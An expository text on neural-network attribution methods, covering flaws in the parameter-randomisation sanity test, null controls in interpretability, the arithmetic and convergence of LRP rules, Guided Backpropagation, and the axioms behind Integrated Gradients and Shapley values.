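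Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within the window, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Binder and colleagues assume that the covariance is not negative, so the fraction is smallest when the covariance is zero. A map of random noise has zero covariance with any other map, so it gets the best possible score even though it contains no information about the network. They prove the same for the Spearman correlation and for the mean squared difference between maps, so switching to either of these measures doesn't solve the problem.

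Adding noise to a method's maps can also improve its result on the test. Suppose the maps before and after randomization have a correlation of 0.8. If we add independent noise to each map, with three times the variance of the original scores, the correlation falls to 0.8/4 = 0.2. The method now seems far more sensitive to the weights, although the noise has only made its maps harder to read.

The gradients of deep ReLU networks behave statistically much like noise, an effect known as gradient shattering. Binder and colleagues compared maps from before and after randomization using the mean squared difference, on a scale where two unrelated maps with an average of zero differ by 2. The gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2, which they call conspicuous. Noise could explain this result, but a method that really was that sensitive to the weights would produce the same number, so the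 score can't distinguish the two cases.

Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a yes-or-no check, but they reject using how much the maps changed to compare two methods that both pass. A method must be sensitive to the weights to explain what a network learned, but greater sensitivity doesn't make it a better method.

A recent method shows how far the amount of change can be from other measures of quality. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, rewrite a ReLU network as the difference between two networks without negative weights and apply LRP to the result, which they call SplitLRP. After they randomized the last three layers of VGG-16, the Spearman correlation between old and new SplitLRP maps was about 1.00, a clear failure. SSIM fell to around 0.5, so by that measure the maps had changed. They also deleted pixels in order of their scores and measured how quickly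 the logit fell, with higher numbers for a faster fall:

| Ranking of pixels (VGG-16) | Score after deleting 20% of the pixels |
| --- | --- |
| SplitLRP, computed at layer 7 | 2.29 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.85 |
| Random order | 1.59 |
| SplitLRP, computed at layer 26 | 1.47 |

The layer-26 maps had changed the most of all the SplitLRP versions under randomization but did worse than a random order here. The layer-7 maps had changed less and beat Integrated Gradients. Being insensitive to the weights isn't an advantage either, because SplitLRP did much worse than a random order on another network, ResNet-18.

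A map that hardly depends on the last layers can still do well when pixels are deleted. One likely reason is that most ImageNet photographs have one main object. A map that marks this object will include pixels that matter to the prediction, even if the method has no information about the predicted class.

### Pictures with one object

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that such images also distort the randomization test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network of the same architecture may also respond mostly to the digit. The two maps then look alike even if the attribution method is faithful to both networks.

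They describe this as confounding. The task determines what the trained network learns, and it also determines which images the experimenter uses, so a comparison on one task mixes the effect of the network with the effect of the task. They propose averaging the difference between the two maps over several tasks t that could include the same image x:

Σₜ [S(x; trained on t) − S(x; random)] · P(t | x)

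The causal vocabulary isn't really necessary. Both maps are of the same image, so the task can't influence the map through the choice of image. The point about test cases is still sound. Two maps can differ only if the trained network should use parts of the image that an untrained one wouldn't.

Yona and Greenfeld built tasks of this kind and compared Guided Backpropagation with the plain gradient. In the simplest task, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to recognize which images were incomplete. For complete digits, this network's Guided Backpropagation map clearly differed from a random network's map.

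In another task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape, if any, each with 99% accuracy. Both attribution methods highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.

They also made pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso next to a baboon. One picture came from a group of five classes that determined the label, and the other from five classes that didn't affect it. They trained a ResNet-18 further on these pairs until it reached about 77% accuracy. In their examples, this network's maps covered only the espresso, while the maps of a random ResNet-18 and of one without the extra training covered both pictures.

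So Guided Backpropagation can pass the test, and Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these results to prefer the plain gradient over it. But their evidence consists of example pictures, and they don't measure how often the maps were right. The networks they compared also differ in their lower layers, which affect Guided Backpropagation maps, so the experiments don't show whether changing the last layer alone would change the maps.

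Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to tell existing methods apart. They suggest comparing methods on a particular task, using synthetic data for which the correct map is known, rather than trying to rule them out altogether.

### Two repaired versions

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test instead. Their Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) deals with noise by averaging the maps of 50 noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, for both the trained and the randomized network, then comparing the averages. It also randomizes from the input upwards, so that trained lower layers can't pass their features to the random layers above.

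On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, averaging made the gradient methods look worse, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation or LRP. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging removes most of the noise, noise explains only a small part of the differences between methods.

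The other version, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel at all. It sorts the scores of each map into bins, as in a histogram, and calculates the entropy:

ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i

The score is the relative rise in entropy after the whole network is randomized, (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained. The reasoning is that a random network has no structure to explain, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered than a map of the trained network. For example, a map with 90% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in another has an entropy of 0.33. If randomization spreads the pixels evenly over four bins, the entropy becomes 1.39, a rise of more than 300%. Pure noise no longer gets a good score, because it is just as disordered before randomization as after.

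However, a histogram doesn't show where the scores are in the image. If randomization moved every high score from the dog to the sky, the entropy would stay the same and the method would score zero, even though its map had changed completely. Efficient MPRT therefore can't replace the yes-or-no check.

The new version changed the ranking considerably. Guided Backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad, which reverses the original recommendation. Hedström and colleagues also included randomly generated maps for comparison. These scored lower than on the original test, but LRP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad each scored slightly below them in some settings. No method was best in every setting. Every method's maps changed to some degree, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no check.

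Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are. A reliable test gives nearly the same scores after a tiny disturbance to the images or weights and different scores after a severe one. On a scale from 0 to 1, all three versions of the test scored between 0.52 and 0.74 across 16 settings. One of the repaired versions scored highest in every setting, but often by less than the margin of error.

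A more recent application shows that the scores are still hard to interpret. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) reports zero or very small values for Grad-CAM on all three tests, for every network. A similarity near zero should be an excellent result, whereas Grad-CAM's SSIM was high in the original experiments. The researchers concluded that the tests don't suit Grad-CAM. They also treated a low score on Efficient MPRT as good, although Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful method to produce a rise.

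### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem on a larger scale. Besides saliency maps, several other kinds of analysis have produced plausible findings in networks with random weights.

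In probing, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of a text from a network's activations. A probe can succeed even on an untrained network, because random layers pass on much of the information in the words. Researchers who conclude from a probe's success that the network has learned to represent the property may therefore be wrong.

The paper's remedy is to test each explanation against an explicit null hypothesis, for example that a network with the same architecture and random weights would give an equally good result. A researcher chooses a statistic T that measures how well the explanation fits, runs the whole analysis on the trained network and on B random ones, and calculates

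p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The paper applies this test to probes for the sentiment of film reviews, using BERT and 100 random copies. Every layer of the trained network did better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. With probes for parts of speech, only the middle layers were statistically distinguishable from the random copies.

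T measures how well an explanation fits, not how similar two maps are, so noise doesn't help a method pass. But the test works less well for attribution, where the paper suggests that T could be the correlation between attribution scores and the measured effects of interventions. In a linear model, gradient times input exactly predicts the effect of setting each feature to zero, whether the weights are trained or random. T is then 1 for every network, so p is also 1, and the test can't reject the null hypothesis even though the method is perfect. Random networks are the right comparison for testing whether training produced some structure, but not for testing whether the scores are accurate.

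The paper itself calls this kind of correction a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well. Its example is a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. An explanation that mentions only A or only B reproduces every output. But if an experimenter sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which the explanation that mentions only B can't predict.

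Researchers have since applied such comparisons to sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed parts of the autoencoders at random values and found that they did almost as well as fully trained ones, with an interpretability score of 0.87 against 0.90. This comparison showed that the measure of success was weak.

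An interpretation can pass a test against a null hypothesis and still be unsupported. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test that accepts a feature as standing for a word if the feature is active unusually often just before that word. The test rejected all 16 meaningless features that the researchers tried. They then removed accepted features from the network one at a time. Of the accepted features they could evaluate, only 45% affected the prediction of their own word more than other predictions, compared with 0.5% of control features. Passing the test was therefore informative, but more than half of the accepted interpretations they evaluated were not supported by the intervention.

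The null hypothesis can also be too hard to reject. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured how closely directions in a language model's activations line up with a set of directions related to morality, and compared them with random directions that had the same statistics as the activations. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, a single dimension held 59% of the variance, so nearly all the random directions pointed the same way. This raised the threshold for a notable result to 0.92 on a scale that ends at 1, which left almost no room for a real finding to exceed it. Reblitz-Richardson proposes rescaling every dimension before drawing the random directions, and checking that a result already known to be real can pass the test.

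## How relevance propagation can lose track of the output

Several versions of LRP failed the randomization test, because their maps hardly changed when the last layer's trained weights were replaced with random ones. The arithmetic of LRP's propagation rules causes this problem, which affects some rules much more than others.

### The rules, worked by hand

Let aᵢ be the activation of neuron i, and wᵢⱼ the weight that connects it to neuron j in the next layer. Neuron i contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to neuron j, and zⱼ is the sum of all the contributions to j. The basic rule, called LRP-0 or LRP-z, divides the relevance of j in proportion to these contributions:

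LRP-0: Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

If two inputs contribute 100 and −99, then zⱼ is 1, and the inputs receive 100 times and −99 times the relevance of the neuron. The epsilon rule limits such extremes by adding a small constant to the denominator:

LRP-ε: Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

The gamma rule favours positive contributions by increasing the positive weights. Here w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise:

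LRP-γ: Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺)] · Rⱼ

The alpha-beta rule divides the positive and negative contributions separately. In its formula, zⱼ⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions to j and zⱼ⁻ is the sum of the negative ones:

LRP-αβ: Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, where α − β = 1

With α = 1 and β = 0, the negative contributions drop out. This is the z-plus rule:

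z-plus: Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how the rules differ:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 4x₂), f = h₁ + h₂

At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the hidden neurons h₁ and h₂ equal 3 and 2, so the output is 5. LRP-0 gives relevance 3 to h₁ and 2 to h₂. The inputs x₁ and x₂ contribute 4 and −1 to h₁, so they receive relevance 4 and −1 from it. They contribute −2 and 4 to h₂ and receive the same amounts from it. In total, x₁ receives 2 and x₂ receives 3.

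Under z-plus, the hidden neurons again get 3 and 2. But h₁ now passes all its relevance to x₁, its only positive input, and h₂ passes all of its to x₂. The inputs x₁ and x₂ therefore get 3 and 2, which reverses their ranking.

| Rule | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP-0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.1 | 1.93 | 2.79 | 4.71 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | 2.42 | 2.58 | 5 |
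| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 2.76 | 2.24 | 5 |
| z-plus | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The last row uses the alpha-beta rule only for the hidden neurons, because the output has no negative contributions to subtract and the rule with α = 2 would double the total there. The epsilon rule loses a little relevance at each layer, and all the other rows conserve the output exactly. So we can't use conservation to determine which of these answers is right.

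A larger γ moves the scores from those of LRP-0 towards those of z-plus. Julia-XAI's software documentation, *LRP Rule Overview*, lists the defaults as γ = 0.25, α = 2 and β = 1. With these defaults, the γ and α-β rules rank the inputs in this example differently.

We can add a second output to the same network, g = 2h₁ − h₂, which equals 4. LRP-0 gives 10 to x₁ and −6 to x₂. Raising x₂ lowers h₁ and raises h₂, so it strongly reduces g. Z-plus gives 4 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, so its scores don't show that x₂ counts against g.

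### When LRP-0 is gradient times input

LRP-0 gives the same scores as gradient times input if the network contains only linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window. To see why, write the relevance of each neuron as its activation times some factor, Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ. An active ReLU neuron has aⱼ = zⱼ, so zⱼ cancels:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · zⱼcⱼ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ, summing over the active neurons

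The factor for neuron i is the weighted sum of the factors above it, which is how backpropagation computes a gradient. At the input, the activation is xᵢ and the factor is ∂f/∂xᵢ, so the relevance is xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. In the example, the input is (2, 1) and the gradient of f is (1, 3), which gives 2 and 3 as in the table. If the neurons have biases, zⱼ must include them for the cancellation to work, and part of the relevance then goes to the biases.

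So LRP-0 adds nothing to gradient times input in these networks and is just as noisy. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), a group that includes several of LRP's developers, report in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* that LRP-0 works well for shallow networks but gives overly complex maps for deep ones. They found that the alpha-beta rule produces cleaner and more pleasing maps, but that these maps barely depend on the class.

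The choice of α and β also tended to depend on depth. According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, while α = 1 and β = 0, the positive-only rule, was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. This is unfortunate, because depth makes the positive-only rule lose information.

### Why positive shares converge

Under z-plus, a neuron never passes a negative share to its inputs, so each layer of the backward pass multiplies the list of relevances by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues showed that a long product of such matrices usually approaches a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of a single vector.

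Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to one neuron below and 40% to the other:

new r₁ = 0.6r₁ + 0.4r₂, new r₂ = 0.4r₁ + 0.6r₂

Suppose relevance starts as (1, 0) to explain the "cat" output and as (0, 1) to explain the "dog" output. The cosine between the two vectors after propagation is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

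| Layers passed | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.923 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.997 |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.9999 |

Each layer preserves the total of the two relevances but cuts the difference between them to a fifth. After ten layers, the difference is about one ten-millionth of what it was. The total is unchanged, but the relevance now carries almost no information about which class it came from.

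In general, a rank-one matrix has the form cγᵀ, where c and γ are vectors. Multiplying it by any starting vector v gives

(cγᵀ)v = (γᵀv) · c

The result is always a multiple of c. Rescaling the map for display removes the size of the multiple, so v can affect only the map's sign. Sixt and colleagues saw z-plus maps change sign when they randomized the last layer. They treated a map and its inverse as the same picture when they calculated the SSIM.

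The theorem does not cover some cases, such as matrices that approach a matrix with two columns at right angles. The first toy network has such columns, because each hidden neuron passes its relevance to a different input. In a real network, neighbouring neurons share many of their positive inputs, so their columns are not at right angles. Convolutions slow the convergence, because each neuron takes input from only a small part of the image. If the filters cover only one position, the relevance converges separately at each position and never mixes across the image.

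Negative entries can prevent the convergence. If a neuron passes 160% of its relevance to one input and −60% to the other, and its neighbour does the reverse, the total is still conserved, but each layer multiplies the difference by 2.2 instead of 0.2. The two classes stay distinct, but any small disturbance in the difference also grows.

### The experiments

The theorem applies to infinitely many layers, so networks with 16 or 50 layers may not converge. Sixt and colleagues measured convergence in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs. They used 200 images and tested eight methods that modify backpropagation, including LRP, Guided Backpropagation and DeepLIFT.

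The random-logit test left the network intact and compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random one. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that converged and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Since the test didn't randomize any weights, the argument that random networks keep much of their behaviour doesn't apply.

They also replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with random vectors, ran the rest of the backward pass, and measured the cosine similarity between the results. It reached at least 0.99 for every method except LRP-z and DeepLIFT. On VGG-16, alpha-beta with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly than the others, but its maps were noisier. Even in the six-layer network, the median cosine similarity for z-plus was within a millionth of 1.

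In one example, Sixt and colleagues compare two z-plus maps of the same picture, computed with VGG-16. One map is meant to explain "Persian cat" and the other "King Charles spaniel", but they look identical. With both maps scaled to run from 0 to 1, the difference between them is 0.00037. A user who saw only the cat map could reasonably believe that it showed evidence for a cat.

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, had already found the same problem in AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used z-plus for every layer except the first. For each image, the maps for the three most likely classes and for ten other random classes were almost identical. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the map for either animal highlighted both.

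They instead pointed out that the same ReLUs are on and the same neurons win the max-pooling whichever class one explains, so relevance can only reach the same pixels. This can't be the whole explanation, because the plain gradient passes through the same ReLUs and pooling windows, and its maps do change with the class.

Few people noticed this defect, according to Sixt and colleagues, because it is easy to blame the network for an unreasonable map and because the usual test images contain only one object. They also acknowledge that the defect may not matter much in some applications. For example, a map of a brain scan can help locate signs of Alzheimer's disease if low-level features are enough to reveal the disease and the scan contains nothing that points to a competing class.

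### How DeepLIFT escapes

DeepLIFT explains the difference between a network's output for the actual input and its output for a reference input, such as a blurred copy of the image. It keeps positive relevance r⁺ and negative relevance r⁻ in separate lists, but the two can affect each other on the way down. Leaving out a condition on which inputs rose above their reference values, the positive list for the layer below is

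W⁺ᵀr⁺ + W⁻ᵀr⁻

Here W⁺ holds the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. In the second term, a negative weight multiplies a negative relevance, which gives a positive number. So if an input suppresses a neuron that counts against the class, it is evidence for the class. Z-plus has no equivalent step.

Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the second term, so that relevance passed only through weights that shared its sign. The altered method was among the fastest to converge, which is good evidence that mixing signs keeps DeepLIFT from converging.

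LRP-ε and DeepLIFT, the two methods that keep track of the class, are closely related. *Relative Attributing Propagation* (Nam, Gur and colleagues, 2019) treats LRP-ε and one version of DeepLIFT as equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks. For DeepLIFT, the equivalence is exact if the reference is zero and there are no biases. Both methods may therefore keep track of the class because they stay close to the gradient.

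Using more negative relevance in LRP makes the maps less clear, though. Nam and colleagues found that positive and negative relevance tend to fall on the same parts of the object. With α = 2 and β = 1, they largely cancel, leaving positive and negative pixels scattered right next to each other. Their own method gives negative scores to the neurons with the least influence. The resulting maps are clearer, with positive scores on the object and negative scores on the background, but a negative score no longer means evidence against the class.

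### Guided Backpropagation as image recovery

Guided Backpropagation also discards negative signals, but because it does this with a ReLU in the backward pass, it isn't a simple product of matrices. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that in a random network with one convolutional layer and enough filters, the Guided Backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever logit it is meant to explain.

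The filters can be pictured as arrows pointing in random directions, and a small patch of the image as another arrow. The ReLU switches off every filter that points away from the patch. The sideways parts of the remaining arrows cancel on average, so their sum points towards the patch. The plain gradient multiplies each arrow by an output weight before adding them up. These weights are positive or negative equally often, so the sum is only noise. Guided Backpropagation sets the negative output weights to zero, so the arrows that are left all have positive weights and their sum reproduces the patch, apart from its overall strength.

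The number of filters needed depends on the size of the patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1 for patches of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. A layer that connects every neuron to the whole image would need far more neurons. In their experiments, even 70,000 recovered a small image less well than 64 convolutional filters.

In a trained network, the map recovers only part of the picture because the filters no longer point in every direction. Patches without edges tend to leave the first layer inactive, so they disappear from the map. What remains looks like a cleaned-up version of the picture and is easy to mistake for an explanation. When Nie and colleagues loaded the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16 and left the later layers random, the map was almost the same as for the fully trained network.

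In another test, a very slight change to a photograph of a panda made VGG-16 classify it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, gradient maps for two random classes differed much more than Guided Backpropagation maps did.

Nie and colleagues conclude that these maps are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. That seems a little too strong, since the trained convolutional layers determine which image patches remain in the map. Gu and colleagues covered the highest-scoring spot of each image with a patch of average colour and measured how far the correct logit fell. On VGG-16 it fell by 0.448 with Guided Backpropagation, 0.376 with the gradient and 0.371 with LRP, compared with 0.081 for a random spot. As with SplitLRP, the map highlighted an important spot even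 though it was insensitive to the last layers.

### The theory behind the rules

LRP's developers justified its rules mathematically with Deep Taylor Decomposition. It starts from the fact that the change in a linear function between two points is the sum of each weight times the change in its input. To explain a neuron, the method picks a "root point", an input at which the neuron would be zero, and gives input i the score wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ), where x is the actual input and x̃ is the root point. It repeats this at each layer, from the output back to the input.

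But a neuron has many root points. The neuron h₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ from the first example equals 3 at (2, 1), and it is zero everywhere on the line x₂ = 2x₁. Three points on that line give three different explanations:

| Root point | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Rule it corresponds to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 4 | −1 | LRP-0 |
| (0.5, 1) | 3 | 0 | z-plus |
| (0.8, 1.6) | 2.4 | 0.6 | w², which picks the nearest root |

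All three account for the whole drop from 3 to 0. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that the theory gives no principled way to choose between them. They prove that if the root points stay fixed under small changes to the input, the result has the form of the gradient times the distance from the root point. If the root points move with the input, the scores gain a term that depends on how they move. The user can choose that movement, so the theory could be used to justify almost any explanation.

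A second problem in deep networks is that the propagation rules don't guarantee that the root point lies in the same linear region as the input. A ReLU network is linear only within small regions of the input space, and the calculation is exact only if both points lie in the same one. Sixt and Landgraf calculated the root points for 1,000 random inputs to a small random network. With γ = 1, only 38.7% had the same gradient as the input, although the theory requires all of them to. None of the four rules they tested reached 100%. About 14% of the γ root points gave the same output as the input, so they couldn't explain that output at all.

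This tiny, untrained network is enough to show that the theory's guarantee fails, but it can't show how misleading the maps of a trained network are. A rule can work well without a theory behind it, but its users then need another reason to choose it. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2019 overview of LRP that recommends asking people what kind of explanation they find most understandable. Explanations chosen this way may be plausible but may not be faithful to the network.

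### The repairs, and what they leave

In 2022, Arras, Osman and Samek defended z-plus with an experiment on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. The relevance fell mostly on the object that each question was about. They also suggested that the convergence might only matter in extremely deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network to 93% accuracy and repeated the experiment with 1,000 maps. The map moved to other objects when they changed the question, but it didn't visibly change when they kept the question and computed the map for a wrong answer.

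This network combines the question with the image features before its final layers, so the question can influence the map through the activations even though the final layers have almost no influence on it. If someone retrained those layers to answer "sphere" instead of "cube", the map would stay almost the same. The map therefore highlights the right object without explaining why the network gave its answer.

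LRP's developers had meanwhile moved to composite rules, which treat layers differently depending on their depth. Kohlbrenner and colleagues report that these usually apply LRP-ε or LRP-0 to the fully connected layers near the output, alpha-beta to the convolutional layers, and often a "flat" rule to the first layer, which divides relevance equally among a neuron's inputs. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses ε near the output, γ in the middle, and another special rule for the input pixels. Composite rules preserve negative relevance in the layers that combine features into classes, and use a less noisy rule in the convolutional layers.

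This restores much of the class information. In a picture of a cat and a dog, Kohlbrenner and colleagues obtained different composite maps for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog", while the uniform rules marked largely the same areas for both. After checking that covering the object lowered the logit more than covering the background did, they measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside hand-drawn boxes around the objects. They report that composites increased this share. Still, relevance inside a box is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, as in the example of the butterfly on a leaf.

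Sixt and colleagues tested composites that use alpha-beta in the convolutional layers and found that the convergence starts again as soon as the backward pass reaches those layers. The upper layers can make one area of the map stronger than another, but they can't change the details within each area. If the last convolutional layer is an 8 by 8 grid, the map is roughly a fixed image in which the upper layers set only the brightness of 64 areas. Such a map can show that the cat's face matters more than the dog's, but it is poor evidence about whether the whiskers or the eyes matter more.

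The repair works less well on ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer. Below that layer, an averaging step spreads the same signal over the whole grid, and the convolutions cover so much of the small grid that relevance mixes across all of it. Composites with γ may do better because γ keeps some negative shares, but a larger γ brings the rule closer to z-plus.

Some recent evidence favors the ε and γ rules. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares LRP rules on networks that classify graphs in which the researchers had planted the relevant nodes. For three kinds of structured pattern, ε and γ always ranked a relevant node first and put about 93% to 98% of the relevance on the planted nodes, clearly more than alpha-beta and z-plus did. For a sparse pattern, all the rules did badly, putting at most 23% there. The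 networks were also less accurate on the sparse pattern, at about 80%, so the rules may not be the only cause of the poor results.

Contrastive LRP keeps z-plus but subtracts one map from another. Gu and colleagues compute the usual map R for the target class, then a second map R′ that starts with the same total score spread evenly over all the other classes. The result is

max(0, R − R′)

The parts the maps have in common cancel out. For the picture with the zebra and the elephant, the contrastive map for each class marked only the correct animal. On AlexNet, covering the highest-scoring spot lowered the logit by 0.209 with the contrastive map, compared with 0.162 with ordinary LRP. On VGG-16 the difference was much smaller, 0.384 compared with 0.371.

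Sixt and colleagues object that the subtraction doesn't undo the convergence. In the example with the 60% and 40% shares, the two maps after three layers are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504). Their difference is (0.008, −0.008), from which contrastive LRP produces (0.008, 0). Rescaling the colours makes this look like a clear explanation. It identifies the right neuron, but it rests on the 0.8% of the relevance that hadn't yet converged, which shrinks further with more layers.

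The subtraction can also remove too much. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) gives a small example in which the penalties from two other classes cancel the relevance of a neuron that matters for the target class. The final relevance then goes to the wrong input. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that maps for similar classes remain similar.

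Another weakness is that even a correct map shows only where the important pixels are. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by using the relevance that LRP gives to hidden-layer channels, each of which may respond to something recognizable such as fur or eyes. Concept relevance propagation lets relevance flow back through one channel at a time and blocks the others, which gives a separate map for each channel. To identify what a channel represents, the method collects the images in which it had the most relevance, rather than those that activated it most.

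In their example, a network recognizes a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The ordinary map highlights the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. The separate maps show channels for red spots, black eyes, and the dotted pattern on the body. The dots have the most relevance, which someone looking at the ordinary map would probably have missed.

The researchers name the concepts by interpreting the example images themselves, as Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge. The method still needs a propagation rule to get from the channel to the pixels. If the layers below the channel use z-plus, the convergence should affect these maps too, and two channels that respond at the same place could get nearly the same map even if they detect different things.

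## What the axioms behind attribution scores guarantee

In the two-neuron network, LRP rules that gave different results all satisfied conservation, so conservation could not show which rule was right. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are based on longer lists of such conditions, called axioms. Their designers choose properties that any good score should have, then prove that a method's scores have them.

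Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms because experiments couldn't show whether a bad attribution was the fault of the method or the network. A proof that a method satisfies the axioms applies to every network. But it guarantees only what the axioms require, which is less than many users of the scores assume.

### What each axiom rules out

Completeness means that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). If the baseline is a distribution of inputs, as is usual for SHAP, the average output over that distribution replaces f(x′). According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), completeness is appealing because it lets each score count as a portion of the entire change. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it most clearly desirable when people use the output as a number, such as an insurance premium estimated from credit records. Completeness rules out occlusion, which gave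 x₁ and x₂ a score of 1 each for the product x₁·x₂ when the output was only 1. It also rules out the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation, which can both give zero where the function has flattened out.

Linearity requires the scores for a combined network a·f + b·g to be the same weighted sum of the scores for f and g. This is useful for ensembles, in which several networks vote. It rules out maps of absolute values. For example, the functions x and −x sum to zero everywhere, so the absolute gradient of their sum is 0, but their separate absolute gradients add up to 2.

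The third axiom, called "dummy" or "sensitivity(b)", requires a score of zero for any feature that the function does not depend on. Without it, a method could divide the total equally among all the features and still satisfy completeness and linearity. LRP's flat rule does something similar within a layer.

Sundararajan and colleagues also require equal scores for networks that compute the same function, and they show that LRP and DeepLIFT can break this rule. For single numbers, finite differences multiply along a chain the way gradients do, because the middle term cancels. They mistakenly deny this in their general explanation, but their example with two inputs is still valid. The objection doesn't apply to LRP-0 in a ReLU network without biases, where LRP-0 equals gradient times input.

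SHAP takes its axioms from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who proved in 1953 that only one way of dividing a team's winnings is complete and linear, gives nothing to useless players, and treats interchangeable players equally. The proof starts with games in which a team wins a prize only if every member of some group is present. Players outside the group are useless, so they get nothing, and the members are interchangeable, so they share the prize equally. Every other game is a weighted sum of these games, so linearity determines how its winnings are divided. For example, f = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with a zero baseline, is a prize of 2 for x₁ alone plus 3 for the pair. So x₁ gets 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 and x₂ gets 1.5.

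Integrated Gradients satisfies axioms similar to those of the Shapley value but can give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with a zero baseline and the input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight path from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective which result to prefer. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) traces such differences to how each method moves from baseline to input. SHAP switches each feature on in a single step, which leaves patterns aligned with the axes in its scores. Dividing that step into smaller ones changes the patterns.

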